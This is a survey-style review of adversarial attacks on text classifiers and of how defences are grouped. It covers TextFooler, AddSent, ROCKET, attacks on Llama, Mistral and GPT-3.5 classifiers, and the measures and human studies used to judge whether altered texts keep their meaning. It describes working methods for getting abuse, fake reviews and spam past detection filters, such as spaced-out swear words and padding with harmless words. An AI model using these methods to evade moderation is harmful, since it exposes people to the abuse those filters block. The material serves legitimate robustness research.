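Surveys of text attacks, like those of image attacks, classify them by the attacker's access to the model and by whether the attacker wants a particular wrong label. They also classify text attacks by granularity, application and type of model.

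Granularity is the unit the attacker changes, which may be a character, a word or a sentence. It largely determines what else the attacker must check. Readers can usually recover a word from a typo, but replacing a word may change the meaning. When Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted HotFlip to a word-level film-review classifier, they therefore accepted only replacements with a similar word vector and the same part of speech. One or two replacements fooled the classifier on only 41 texts, or 2% of those it had classified correctly. They concluded that word-level attacks were less of a threat, but later attackers disproved this by using looser rules and more replacements.

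The application affects what counts as an error. A classifier errs by choosing the wrong label from a list, but a translation can be wrong in countless ways. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the attacker wants "22°C" to appear in a German translation of "Save me it's over 100°F" and succeeds by changing 100 to 102. The attack is invalid if the attacker must preserve the meaning, but valid if the sentence only has to avoid looking suspicious.

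The type of model affects which edits work. Word-level models typically treat every misspelling as the same unknown word. A character-level model computes a vector for any string of letters, and a typo can change that vector substantially. In the classifier that Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked, the nearest neighbour of "loral", a misspelling of "local", was "moral".

Zhang and colleagues use five groupings. Huq and Pervin, a year later, use most of the same ones but give them different weight:

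| Grouping | Zhang and colleagues | Huq and Pervin |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Main division | Column in the tables |
| Granularity | Column in the tables | Main division, with an extra "multi-level" class |
| Particular wrong label or any | Column in the tables | Defined in the text |
| Application | Column in the tables and a separate discussion | Column in the tables |
| Type of model | Column in the tables | No grouping |

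Zhang and colleagues split similar attacks between their two main divisions, white-box and black-box. They group white-box attacks mostly by technique, often by the image attack they derive from, such as FGSM or Carlini-Wagner, but they group black-box attacks by the kind of edit, so a reader looking for every attack that swaps synonyms has to search both divisions. Their table also lists HotFlip as a character-level attack and has no entry for how it limits the perturbation, although the original paper includes a word-level version and a 10% limit.

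Huq and Pervin's levels are easier to use, but some attacks fit more than one. Huq and Pervin put the TextBugger attack at the character level, although one of its five kinds of edit replaces a word with another of similar meaning. They also write that, at the sentence level, attackers had only inserted new sentences, though Zhang and colleagues had already counted paraphrases as a type of adversarial example.

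### Sentences added to an intact passage

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) attacks models that answer questions about a Wikipedia paragraph. The attack adds a sentence to the end of the paragraph and leaves the original text unchanged. In one example, the paragraph reports that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in that game. A model answered correctly at first, but answered "Jeff Dean" after the attack added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV."

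Their main method, AddSent, builds such sentences in four steps:

1. Change the question so that it asks about something else. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. Pick a fake answer of the same type as the real one, such as "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
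4. Have crowdworkers correct the grammar and reject sentences that contradict the real answer. Of up to five approved versions, use the one that makes the model answer worst.

Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping answers, fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. A variant that adds a randomly chosen approved sentence, without querying the model, still lowered the average to about 47%. Another variant, AddAny, searches for ten words, grammatical or not, that cause the model to answer incorrectly. It cut the average for four models to 6.7%, but could take thousands of queries per question.

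These attacks work because the models are what Jia and Liang call overstable, meaning that they fail to react to differences that matter, such as the one between Super Bowl XXXIII and Champ Bowl XXXIV. Adversarial attacks usually exploit the opposite weakness, oversensitivity. For example, an image classifier fooled by faint noise is reacting to a change that should not matter.

Limits on distance do not describe this attack well. The added sentence has eleven words, and a limit of eleven changed words would also let the attacker replace "John Elway" in the original, which changes only two words but makes a different answer correct. A limit on changes in meaning does not fit either, because the added sentence makes a new statement. Jia and Liang ask that the altered example be "somehow 'close'" to the original, but their working rule is that the addition must not contradict the correct answer,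 so whether a sentence is allowed depends on the question.

The surveys classify the attack in very different ways. Xu and colleagues list it by task, under reading comprehension. Zhang and colleagues created a black-box group for it called "concatenation adversaries", and describe the added sentences as distracting but meaningless. That description fits AddAny's word strings, but not the sentence about Jeff Dean, which has a meaning. Roth and colleagues concentrate on changes to individual tokens, and their main table lists the attack only by its goal.

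### Four components of an attack

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, stopped classifying whole attacks and classified their parts. TextAttack is a software library that builds each attack from four components:

- The goal function decides whether the attack has succeeded, for instance because the label is now wrong.
- The constraints decide which altered texts are acceptable.
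- The transformation generates possible edits to a text.
- The search method decides which edits to try, and in what order.

One of their examples is the sentence "Perfect performance by the actor", which a BERT classifier labelled positive with 99% confidence. TextFooler changed "Perfect" to "Spotless", and the label became negative with 100% confidence. Any label other than "positive" would have satisfied the goal function. The transformation supplied "spotless" as a near neighbour of "perfect", the substitution met the constraints, and the search method determined where to make it.

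The same components describe HotFlip, TextFooler and DeepWordBug, a character-level attack that needs no gradient:

| Component | HotFlip (character version) | DeepWordBug | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal function | Any wrong label | Any wrong label, or a chosen one | Any wrong label |
| Constraints | At most 10% of characters changed; no edit may produce another real word | Limit on the number of character edits | Similar word vector, same part of speech, similar sentence; no changes to words such as "the" |
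| Transformation | Replace, insert or delete a character | Replace, insert, delete or swap characters | Replace a word with one of up to 50 near neighbours |
| Search method | Beam search guided by the gradient | Most important words first | Most important words first |

TextFooler takes its neighbours from a special embedding that pushes opposites apart, which reduces the risk of offering "bad" in place of "good".

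DeepWordBug and TextFooler use the same search method, as do half of the 16 attacks in the library. A survey arranged by granularity separates the two attacks, and one arranged by access groups them without showing what they share. Roth and colleagues criticise earlier surveys, including that of Zhang and colleagues, for this reason. Many attacks differ in only one component, so a trivial change can move an attack to another category. Their own survey therefore classifies the components of attacks, and divides transformations by the source of the replacements, such as common typos, lookalike characters, synonym lists, embeddings or a language model's predictions.

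Dividing attacks into components also makes them easy to adapt. A researcher can turn TextFooler into an attack on translation models by replacing its goal function with one that requires every word of the translation to change. Jia and Liang's attack also fits this scheme, though Morris and colleagues don't include it. Its transformation adds a sentence, its constraint is that the sentence must not contradict the correct answer, and its search method tries up to five candidate sentences and picks the one that leads to the model's worst answer.

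The scheme has no component for what the attacker knows, so readers have to infer it. Morris and colleagues record HotFlip's gradient as part of the transformation. Roth and colleagues treat gradients as a way of scoring edits, which is part of the search method. Both choices are defensible, but a table of components should list what the attacker knows separately.

### The size of the search

Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, give the number of altered texts an attacker could try. If a text has *W* words and each has *T* possible substitutes, every word has *T* + 1 options, counting the original, so there are

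(*T* + 1)^*W* − 1

altered texts. For 20 words with 10 substitutes each, this is 11²⁰ − 1, or about 7 × 10²⁰. At a million queries a second, trying them all would take about 21 million years.

TextFooler's greedy search needs far fewer queries. Ranking the 20 words by deletion takes 20 queries, and trying 10 substitutes for each word takes at most 200 more. The total is usually below 220 because the search stops when the label changes.

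Ranking the words only once, on the original text, saves queries, but the ranking can become outdated as the text changes. The search may also miss two substitutions that work only together. A more thorough greedy search tests every remaining word again after each substitution, which takes up to 2,100 queries in this example. A beam search that keeps eight altered texts at each stage could take about 15,400 queries.

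Yoo and colleagues tested whether the extra queries are worthwhile. They attacked BERT on reviews from the website Yelp, using three sources of substitutes: a word embedding, and the dictionary-like databases HowNet and WordNet. Each source came with its own constraints. These are the success rates, with the average number of queries in brackets:

| Search method | Embedding | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
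| Words in random order | 29.9% (61) | 72.3% (279) | 53.9% (118) |
| Words ranked by deletion | 33.7% (189) | 91.9% (364) | 54.3% (238) |
| Beam search, eight texts | 42.7% (5,546) | 95.6% (19,810) | 67.3% (9,674) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 96.6% (62,346) | 74.9% (28,971) |

(A particle swarm repeatedly alters and recombines a population of texts, here 60 of them.)

The choice of substitutes and constraints mattered more than the search method. With the same deletion ranking, attack success ranged from 34% to 92%. TextFooler's word ranking was barely better than random order in two of the three settings.

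Researchers who introduce a new search method often also change the permitted substitutions, so a higher success rate may simply reflect looser rules. Yoo and colleagues criticise the original comparison between TextFooler and an earlier genetic algorithm on these grounds. The same problem still appears in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), where a new genetic attack lowers accuracy further than two rivals but typically changes almost twice as many words, so the search method cannot explain the whole difference.

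### From BERT to larger language models

Jin and colleagues published their TextFooler results in 2019, when BERT was among the strongest models for classifying text. They attacked 1,000 texts from each dataset:

| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (short film reviews) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| AG News (news topics) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
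| Yelp (customer reviews) | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Fake News (whole articles) | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

A small percentage of changed words can still mean many edits if the text is long. The film reviews are short, so 16.7% of the words in one is about three, but 11.7% of the words in a fake news article is more than a hundred.

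The results also depended on allowing the attacker many queries. When Liu and colleagues limited TextFooler to 100 queries per text, its success rate against BERT on IMDB was 7.1%, compared with 85% in the original experiment. Ranking the words of an average IMDB review takes 215 queries, so the attacker reaches the limit before trying any substitutes.

More recent experiments use general-purpose language models as classifiers by prompting them for a label. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, attacked two small open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and assumed that the attacker sees only the models' text output, not their scores. They therefore prompted the model for several guesses at the label and a confidence rating for each, from "lowest" to "highest". They kept a synonym if it lowered the resulting confidence score, and changed at most five words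 per text.

On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, Llama's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 72.7% and Mistral's from 87.9% to 71.8%. On AG News, Llama's fell from 61.6% to 43.1% and Mistral's from 66.0% to 40.8%. These drops are much smaller than BERT's, but they are weak evidence that the newer models are more robust, because TextFooler, the attack used against BERT, had real confidence scores and no five-word limit.

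Some of the successful attacks are also doubtful. In one, the attackers changed "a refreshingly serious look at young women" to "a blithely serious heed at young women", and Llama's label went from positive to negative, but a person might also be unsure how to label the second phrase.

Liu and colleagues got higher success rates with a transfer attack. They prepared synonym substitutions on an ensemble of smaller classifiers, then allowed ten attempts per text on the target model. On Yelp reviews, the attack succeeded 65.0% of the time against Llama-3-8B, 72.9% against Mistral-7B and 64.4% against GPT-3.5. On AG News, it succeeded between 32% and 42% of the time. Llama's accuracy on Yelp was 94.2% before the attack, which would reduce it to about 33%.

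These targets were several generations behind the leading models when the results appeared in 2026. *JevAdvBench* (2026) reports that synonym substitutions, search-based attacks and distracting sentences "barely move" Jev, a newer model for making decisions with calibrated confidence. This result covers only one model, but it is why the benchmark uses a different threat model. The attacker writes the description of the situation that Jev has to judge, rather than editing someone else's text.

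## When a changed text still means the same

Researchers who attack text models have tried several measures in place of the norm to check that an altered text still deserves its original label. *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019) explains that some apply to the raw text and others to vectors.

### What replaces the norm

| Measure | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
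| Edit distance | The fewest characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other | Meaning (removing "not" and a space takes four edits) |
| Words changed | The number or share of words that differ | Which words they are |
| Cosine similarity of word vectors | The angle between the vectors of the old and new words | Opposites, which often have similar vectors |
| Cosine similarity of sentence vectors | The angle between two vectors that each represent a whole text | A single decisive word in a long text |
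| Word Mover's Distance | The least total distance that the word vectors of one text must travel to match those of the other | Opposites and word order |
| Perplexity | How unpredictable a language model finds the text | Whether it agrees with the original |
| Grammar checker | Breaches of grammatical rules | Whether it agrees with the original |

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

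cos(*p*, *q*) = Σ *pᵢqᵢ* / (‖*p*‖ ‖*q*‖).

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Word Mover's Distance ignores word order, so it is zero between "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". A perplexity of 50 means that the language model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely words.

Suppose a restaurant review reads "The food was good". One attacker changes "good" to "nice", and another changes it to "bad". In the invented embedding used earlier, "good" is at (0.50, 0.80), "nice" is at (0.10, 0.70) and "bad" is at (0.60, 0.40).

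| Measure | "good" to "nice" | "good" to "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | 4 | 3 |
| Words changed | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Cosine similarity of the two words | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Word Mover's Distance | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Grammatical errors | 0 | 0 |
| Correct label | Positive | Negative |

(The Word Mover's Distance is 0.10 because the changed word makes up a quarter of the text and moves a distance of 0.41.) Only edit distance differs between the two changes, and it is smaller for the one that reverses the label. Perplexity would not help either, since both new sentences are ordinary.

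TextFooler uses an embedding that pushes words with opposite meanings apart, but its substitutions can still change what a text means. It turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier changed its label from positive to negative, and many readers would do the same.

Sentence vectors can also fail to capture what a text does. *WADBERT* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious web requests, reports sentence similarities of 0.92 and 0.97 for one word-substitution attack on two datasets. It warns that such scores do not guarantee that an altered request is still valid or still carries out its original attack.

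### Thresholds matched to human judgement

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) lists four things an attacker may need to preserve, and illustrates each with a change that breaks it in Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" alters the meaning, and changing "compare" to "compares" breaks the grammar. A string of typos moves the text too far from the original spelling. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning but looks suspicious.

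Rewording a text without changing its meaning usually leaves its correct label unchanged. But if a classifier sorts passages into modern and early modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the correct label even though the meaning stays the same.

Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler and the genetic attack from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), both of which were supposed to preserve meaning and grammar without arousing suspicion. The 2018 paper had reported that people found its altered texts similar to the originals. Morris and colleagues object to asking about similarity, because people tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words. They instead asked crowdworkers whether the changes preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ten people judged each of 100 successful examples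 for every combination of attack and dataset. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both below 4 ("agree").

An automatic grammar checker, LanguageTool, found that 38% of the altered texts contained more errors than their originals. The share was 50% for TextFooler and 32% for the genetic attack. People almost never make some of these errors, such as "a grates, lanky flick". When crowdworkers saw a shuffled mix of original film reviews and TextFooler's versions, they identified 69.2% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, but mistook 43% of the altered reviews for originals.

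Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's rules without changing its search method. The original attack accepted a substitute word if the cosine similarity between its vector and the old word's was at least 0.5 (an angle of up to 60 degrees). They used people's ratings of word pairs and altered texts to raise this minimum to 0.9 (about 26 degrees) and to set the minimum for sentence vectors at 0.98. They also rejected any change that introduced an error detected by LanguageTool.

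| Dataset | Attack success before | Attack success after | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |

On two further datasets, where the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another, the success rate fell by 80 and 87 percentage points.

The word threshold caused most of the fall in success rates. When the researchers removed it and kept the other rules, the rates rose to between 53% and 87%. Removing the grammar check raised them by less than two points. The result therefore depends heavily on the word threshold, which probably excludes some good synonyms along with the bad ones. The result is strong evidence that the original success rates were inflated, but the new rates may underestimate how often a valid adversarial example exists.

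### What readers notice

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran a much larger study, with 378 participants and nine word-level attacks. They used the TextAttack library to attack classifiers for film and business reviews, and kept only texts of at most 50 words. Each participant first saw five altered texts mixed with five unrelated originals. Participants labelled each text positive or negative, rated its clarity and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Later they saw altered texts next to their originals.

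Dyrmishi and colleagues call an altered text valid if people give it its original label. Participants did so for 71.9% of the altered texts, and the researchers conclude that people would put 28% of adversarial examples in a different class. But participants also disagreed with the dataset's label on 11% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for only about 17 of those 28 percentage points.

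Results varied widely between attacks. For BAE and CLARE, participants chose the original label only 55.4% of the time, little better than random guessing. For TextFooler, they chose it 85.9% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 88.8% for unaltered texts.

TextFooler therefore did well on labels after doing badly on meaning. Both findings can be true because a review can lose much of its detail and still be clearly negative. Participants who compared TextFooler's texts with the originals rated how well they preserved the meaning at 2.47 out of 4, which was still the third-highest score of the nine attacks. The difference between labels and meaning also helps explain why Jin and colleagues, who asked people for labels, got a more favourable result for their attack than Morris and colleagues, who asked about meaning.

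All nine attacks did badly on naturalness. Participants thought a computer had altered 60.3% of the adversarial texts, compared with 21.4% of the originals. When told how many words the attacker had changed, they correctly picked out 52.4% of the changed words. Clarity seemed to matter a great deal, since participants suspected 87% of the adversarial texts they found least clear but only 26% of those they found clearest.

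The number of changed words had no measurable effect on validity, although texts with more changes looked more suspicious. Limiting the number of edits may therefore help an attacker avoid notice without making the text more likely to keep its true label.

The two studies conflict on grammar checkers. Morris and colleagues prefer them to human judges because grammar follows rules. But a text can pass a checker and still seem wrong to a reader. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that people saw new errors in 40.6% of altered texts, while LanguageTool found errors of any kind in only 17.7%.

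The participants knew that a computer had altered some of the texts, and they judged only short reviews in English. Someone skimming a long article would probably notice fewer changes.

### Automatic scores and human ratings in newer work

The gap between automatic scores and human judgement has persisted. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) used beam search to replace or delete words, with a language model proposing the replacements. The attack succeeded more than 99% of the time in their automatic evaluation. Against an adversarially trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, it fooled the classifier on every text in a fact-checking dataset, with an average meaning score of 0.84 out of 1.

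By contrast, human judges in a 2024 shared task found that only 7% of samples from the attack preserved the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. The samples came only from the fact-checking dataset, and 96% targeted RoBERTa, so the figures may not hold for the other tasks.

Fazla and colleagues suspect that deleting words caused much of the nonsensical text. They suggest that the language model may have caused many of the changes in meaning, because it generates words that fit the context, and antonyms often fit as well as synonyms. BAE and CLARE also use a language model to choose substitutes, which may be why their validity was so low.

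Researchers now often ask a large language model to judge whether two texts mean the same thing, which is cheaper than asking people. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), two people checked a model's judgements on 150 examples. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.68 between the model and one person, 0.64 between the model and the other, and 0.63 between the two people. The model agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with each other, but none of the agreement was close to perfect.

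*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) tested two such judges by planting known errors in edits that both had accepted. Both judges accepted at most 10% of the texts with reversed opinions. In most of these, the planted phrase had changed one aspect of a mixed review and left the overall opinion intact. These judges can therefore detect the "good" to "bad" substitution that the distance measures miss, although small changes of meaning in long texts remain difficult to detect.

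### Attackers with no need to hide

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that security research should not require changes to be hidden. Someone who posts abuse wants to get past the filter and be understood, and a visible misspelling doesn't prevent either. In their example, a synonym attack on a crude sentence about a toaster changes "toaster" to "wassailer" and "place" to "topographic", which makes the sentence nearly unintelligible. A real attacker would instead put a space inside the swear word and add "peace peace peace" at the end.

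Chen and colleagues give first priority to fooling the detector, preserving the malicious meaning and using few queries. Small changes and fluent writing come second. They accept that fluent spam and fake news get more of the responses an attacker wants, but would sacrifice fluency when it conflicts with the first three goals.

Their own attack, ROCKET, adds harmless words to the text, then makes random typos in other words until the label changes. They tested it on ten datasets of material such as abuse, fake reviews and spam, using BERT classifiers that revealed only their decisions. These are the results on abusive tweets, with human ratings of how well each attack preserved the malicious meaning in toxic text:

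| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Meaning preserved (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.4% | 78 | 0.87 |
| BERT-Attack | 56.8% | 139 | 0.35 |
| ROCKET | 72.4% | 19 | 1.98 |

ROCKET also fooled a detector of computer-generated reviews 97.2% of the time, using 37 queries on average. But it succeeded only 1.1% and 6.5% of the time on the two spam datasets, and none of the other attacks exceeded 2.2%. The experiments support the argument well for abuse and fake reviews, but they do not show that crude edits get much spam past a good filter.

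Perplexity can be a misleading measure of fluency. ROCKET damaged grammar more than the other attacks did, yet its texts scored as more fluent. Chen and colleagues suspect that the language model used for scoring had been trained on so much informal web text, with its typos and stray phrases, that it assigned them a high probability.

Dyrmishi and colleagues take the opposite view of naturalness, arguing that fake news or a phishing email fails if its wording makes readers suspicious. Both sides agree that the malicious meaning has to survive. Whether the text must also look unaltered depends on its readers, as it does in the rules Gilmer and colleagues drew up for attackers. Misspelt abuse still hurts, but a phishing email has to look genuine to win the victim's trust.

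### How the standard changes the success rate

The published success rate of TextFooler on short film reviews is one of at least four that a researcher could report:

| What counts as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The classifier's label changes | 86.6% |
| The label changes, and readers still give the original label | About 74% |
| The label changes, and readers think a person wrote the text | About 33% |
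| The label changes under thresholds matched to human judgement | 10.6% |

The two middle figures are rough estimates. Each is 86.6% multiplied by the share of TextFooler's texts that passed the corresponding test with Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants. That study used different texts and classifiers from those behind the first figure. The last figure comes from rerunning the attack under stricter rules.

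The standard can also change which attack looks more dangerous. With TextFooler's original constraints on the same film reviews, the genetic search succeeded 95.0% of the time and TextFooler's search 91.1%. In the original comparison, TextFooler's search did better, but Yoo and colleagues also criticise that comparison for its unequal rules.

The choice of standard matters even more for abusive tweets. ROCKET's 72.4% success rate stays almost the same if an attack only has to get the message across, but it falls close to zero if nobody may notice the change, because every altered text contains added words and usually typos. TextFooler would rank higher under the second standard, although it fooled the filter on only about one tweet in ten and often garbled the abuse.

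Chen and colleagues limit their argument to security. They still consider careful synonym substitutions useful for testing how well a model handles unfamiliar wording, or for producing extra training data. For those purposes the original label must remain correct, but it does not matter whether a reader can tell that someone edited the text.

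## How surveys group defences

A spelling corrector placed in front of a text classifier could undo many of the typos that ROCKET makes. Similarly, a JPEG filter compresses each image before classification to try to remove the perturbation along with other fine detail. In randomised smoothing, the defender adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies them all and takes the most common label. A theorem then gives, at a chosen confidence level, a distance within which no change to the input can alter that label.

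Surveys classify the same defences differently. Some sort them by where they act or what they change, and others by how they stop an attack or what they guarantee. Most of these schemes were designed for images. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) proposes one for text, or natural language processing, and *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) proposes one for models that match pictures with text.

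| Scheme | Main classes | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Gradient masking; robust optimisation; detection | How the defence stops the attack |
| Akhtar and Mian | Changed training or input; changed network; external add-on | Which part of the system the defender changes |
| Biggio and Roli | Reactive; proactive | Whether the defence answers past attacks or anticipates future ones |
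| Goyal and colleagues | Adversarial training; perturbation control; certification | Partly the method, partly the guarantee |
| Fu and Zhang | Training-time; test-time adaptation; training-free | When the defence acts, and whether parameters change |

### Where a defence acts and what it changes

In their 2018 survey, Akhtar and Mian sort defences into three classes. The first changes the training procedure or the test input. The second changes the network itself, for example by adding layers or using a different loss function. The third attaches external models to an unchanged network. They also separate "complete" defences, which must label an adversarial example correctly, from "detection only" defences, which only have to flag it.

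The survey puts JPEG compression in the same class as adversarial training, on the grounds that neither deals directly with the model. That is true of compression, but adversarial training changes the model's parameters. The survey is also inconsistent, listing ordinary adversarial training under changed training but the PGD-based version by Madry and colleagues under changes to the network.

In the 2021 sequel, Akhtar and colleagues moved adversarial training to "model alteration", gave input transformation its own class, and kept external modules, mainly detectors, as the third. They grouped most defences by what they change, but reviewed certified defences separately because these all aim to provide a guarantee, although most of them work by altering the model.

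Fu and Zhang group defences by when they act and whether they update the model's parameters. Their main example is CLIP, which scores how well an image matches descriptions such as "This is a photo of a cat" and picks the best match. A training-time defence uses adversarial examples to adjust either the part of CLIP that processes images or a learned prompt. Test-time adaptation tunes the prompts as inputs arrive, without labels. A training-free defence alters the image or the vectors CLIP computes, but not the parameters. Their table lists ten training-time methods, two test-time adaptation methods and four training-free methods.

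The overview concludes that training-free defences perform better than adversarial fine-tuning. On a dataset of pet photographs, ten-step PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 cut undefended CLIP to 1.0% accuracy. The best of three fine-tuning methods kept accuracy at 41.2%, and a training-free method called COLA kept it at 77.2%. But the overview does not state whether the attacker took the defences into account. This matters most for the training-free methods, because defences that clean up the input have often failed once attackers allowed for them. The experiment also leaves out test-time adaptation, so it cannot rank all three classes of defence.

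### Past attacks and future ones

Biggio and Roli divide defences into reactive and proactive, a scheme that comes from computer security. A reactive defender spots new attacks, retrains the classifier on them and has experts check its decisions. A proactive defender tries to stop attacks before they happen. Proactive defences may provide security by design, which should hold even if the attacker knows everything, or security by obscurity, which relies on hiding information from the attacker.

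The same technique can be reactive or proactive. Retraining is reactive when it uses real attacks and proactive when it uses simulated ones, as in adversarial training. Detection falls into three categories: noticing new kinds of attack is reactive, rejecting inputs far from the training data is security by design, and spotting an attacker's probing queries is security by obscurity. The scheme helps someone running a spam filter decide what to do before and after an attack, but it groups together methods that work in very different ways.

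### When a defence counts as gradient masking

Xu and colleagues sort defences by how they stop an attack. Gradient masking keeps the attacker from getting a useful gradient. Robust optimisation trains the model to classify adversarial examples correctly, and detection identifies them so that the classifier can leave them unlabelled. Silva and Najafirad (2020) use the same three classes in *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness*. Both surveys divide robust optimisation into adversarial training, regularisation (extra terms in the loss that make the model less sensitive to small changes) and certified defences.

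Xu and colleagues define gradient masking as deliberately hiding the gradient. By contrast, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, treat it as an effect that a designer may cause by accident. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as robust to white-box attackers, and none had a certificate. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training.

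Athalye and colleagues also describe how to recognise the effect. A one-step attack should never do better than an iterative one, nor a black-box attack better than a white-box one, because the stronger attacker can do anything the weaker one can. A much larger perturbation budget should raise the success rate, and an unlimited budget should raise it to 100%. Random sampling should not find adversarial examples that a gradient search misses. If any of these checks fails, the gradients are probably unreliable.

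"Gradient masking" describes a reason why a defence appeared to work, so nobody can reliably assign a new defence to this class until someone has attacked it. Defences in this class also fail by definition, because masking leaves the adversarial examples in place. Designers therefore learn little about which new ideas to avoid from the finding that these defences tend to fail.

Xu and colleagues divide most gradient-masking defences by the three causes that Athalye and colleagues identified: missing or incorrect gradients, random gradients, and gradients that become extremely large or small. This obscures the designers' aims. The class includes image compression, random resizing and networks that "purify" a picture, although their designers meant to remove or disrupt the perturbation. However, Xu and colleagues count reducing an image's colour depth as detection when the defender does it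 to see whether the label changes. They list adversarial training with FGSM under robust optimisation, while noting that it also causes gradient masking.

Regularisation is also hard to separate from masking. Silva and Najafirad describe masked models as having a very smooth loss near the data, and regularisation as limiting changes in the gradient, but one model could fit both descriptions. Akhtar and Mian discuss both approaches under a single heading. A gradient-free attack can help tell them apart, because it may still succeed against a model that only hides its gradient.

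### Why text surveys join detection and correction

Goyal and colleagues divide perturbation control into two parts. The first identifies altered texts and sometimes corrects them. The second, direction control, restricts the perturbations used in training, for instance so that they point towards real words. The scheme also has a miscellaneous class for defences that don't fit elsewhere.

Image surveys usually separate detection from cleaning because a defender can do either without the other. For example, a JPEG filter compresses every image without checking whether it is adversarial, and a detector can reject an image without working out which pixel values changed or by how much.

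Detecting a misspelling is most of the work of correcting it, because a corrector that does not recognise "mooP" can look for a similar word that fits the sentence. One method in the survey checks each word for tampering, hides the suspicious ones and uses BERT to help recover the original words from the context. According to Goyal and colleagues, correcting altered texts as well as identifying them is useful because the texts can then be kept as training data.

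One survey's table of methods suggests that defences both identify and correct perturbations mainly when those are typos. All four defences against misspellings do both. Nine others only identify perturbations, and eight of those deal with changes to whole words. If an attacker replaces "film" with "movie", the new word is spelled correctly and fits the sentence, so a corrector has no obvious error to repair.

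The class also includes methods that do neither task in the ordinary sense. One gives all synonyms the same code, so that swapping them has no effect, but does not identify altered texts. Another blocks suspicious texts and is listed in the table as correction. The survey lists one paper on perturbing word embeddings under three subheadings, two in adversarial training and one in perturbation control.

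These overlaps also appear in later work. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same three classes and adds regularisation as a fourth. It cites one 2021 paper by Dong and colleagues as an example of adversarial training, of perturbation control and of certification.

### Three defences in six schemes

The next table shows where the spelling corrector, the JPEG filter and randomised smoothing belong in each scheme. Entries in italics follow from a scheme's definitions, and the others are the surveys' own placements.

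| Scheme | JPEG filter | Spelling corrector | Randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Gradient masking | *No clear class* | *Robust optimisation or gradient masking* |
| Akhtar and Mian | Changed training or input | *Changed input or external add-on* | *No clear class* |
| Akhtar and colleagues | Input transformation | *Input transformation* | Certified defence |
| Biggio and Roli | *Proactive, by design or by obscurity* | *Proactive or reactive* | *Proactive, by design* |
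| Goyal and colleagues | *Outside the scheme; closest to perturbation control* | Perturbation control | Certification or perturbation control |
| Fu and Zhang | *Training-free* | *Training-free* | *Training-free or training-time* |

The JPEG filter is the easiest to classify, except in Biggio and Roli's scheme, where its category depends on how it works. It provides security by design if compression removes the perturbation, but security by obscurity if it only prevents the attacker from computing a gradient. The filter's designer may not know which applies until someone attacks it.

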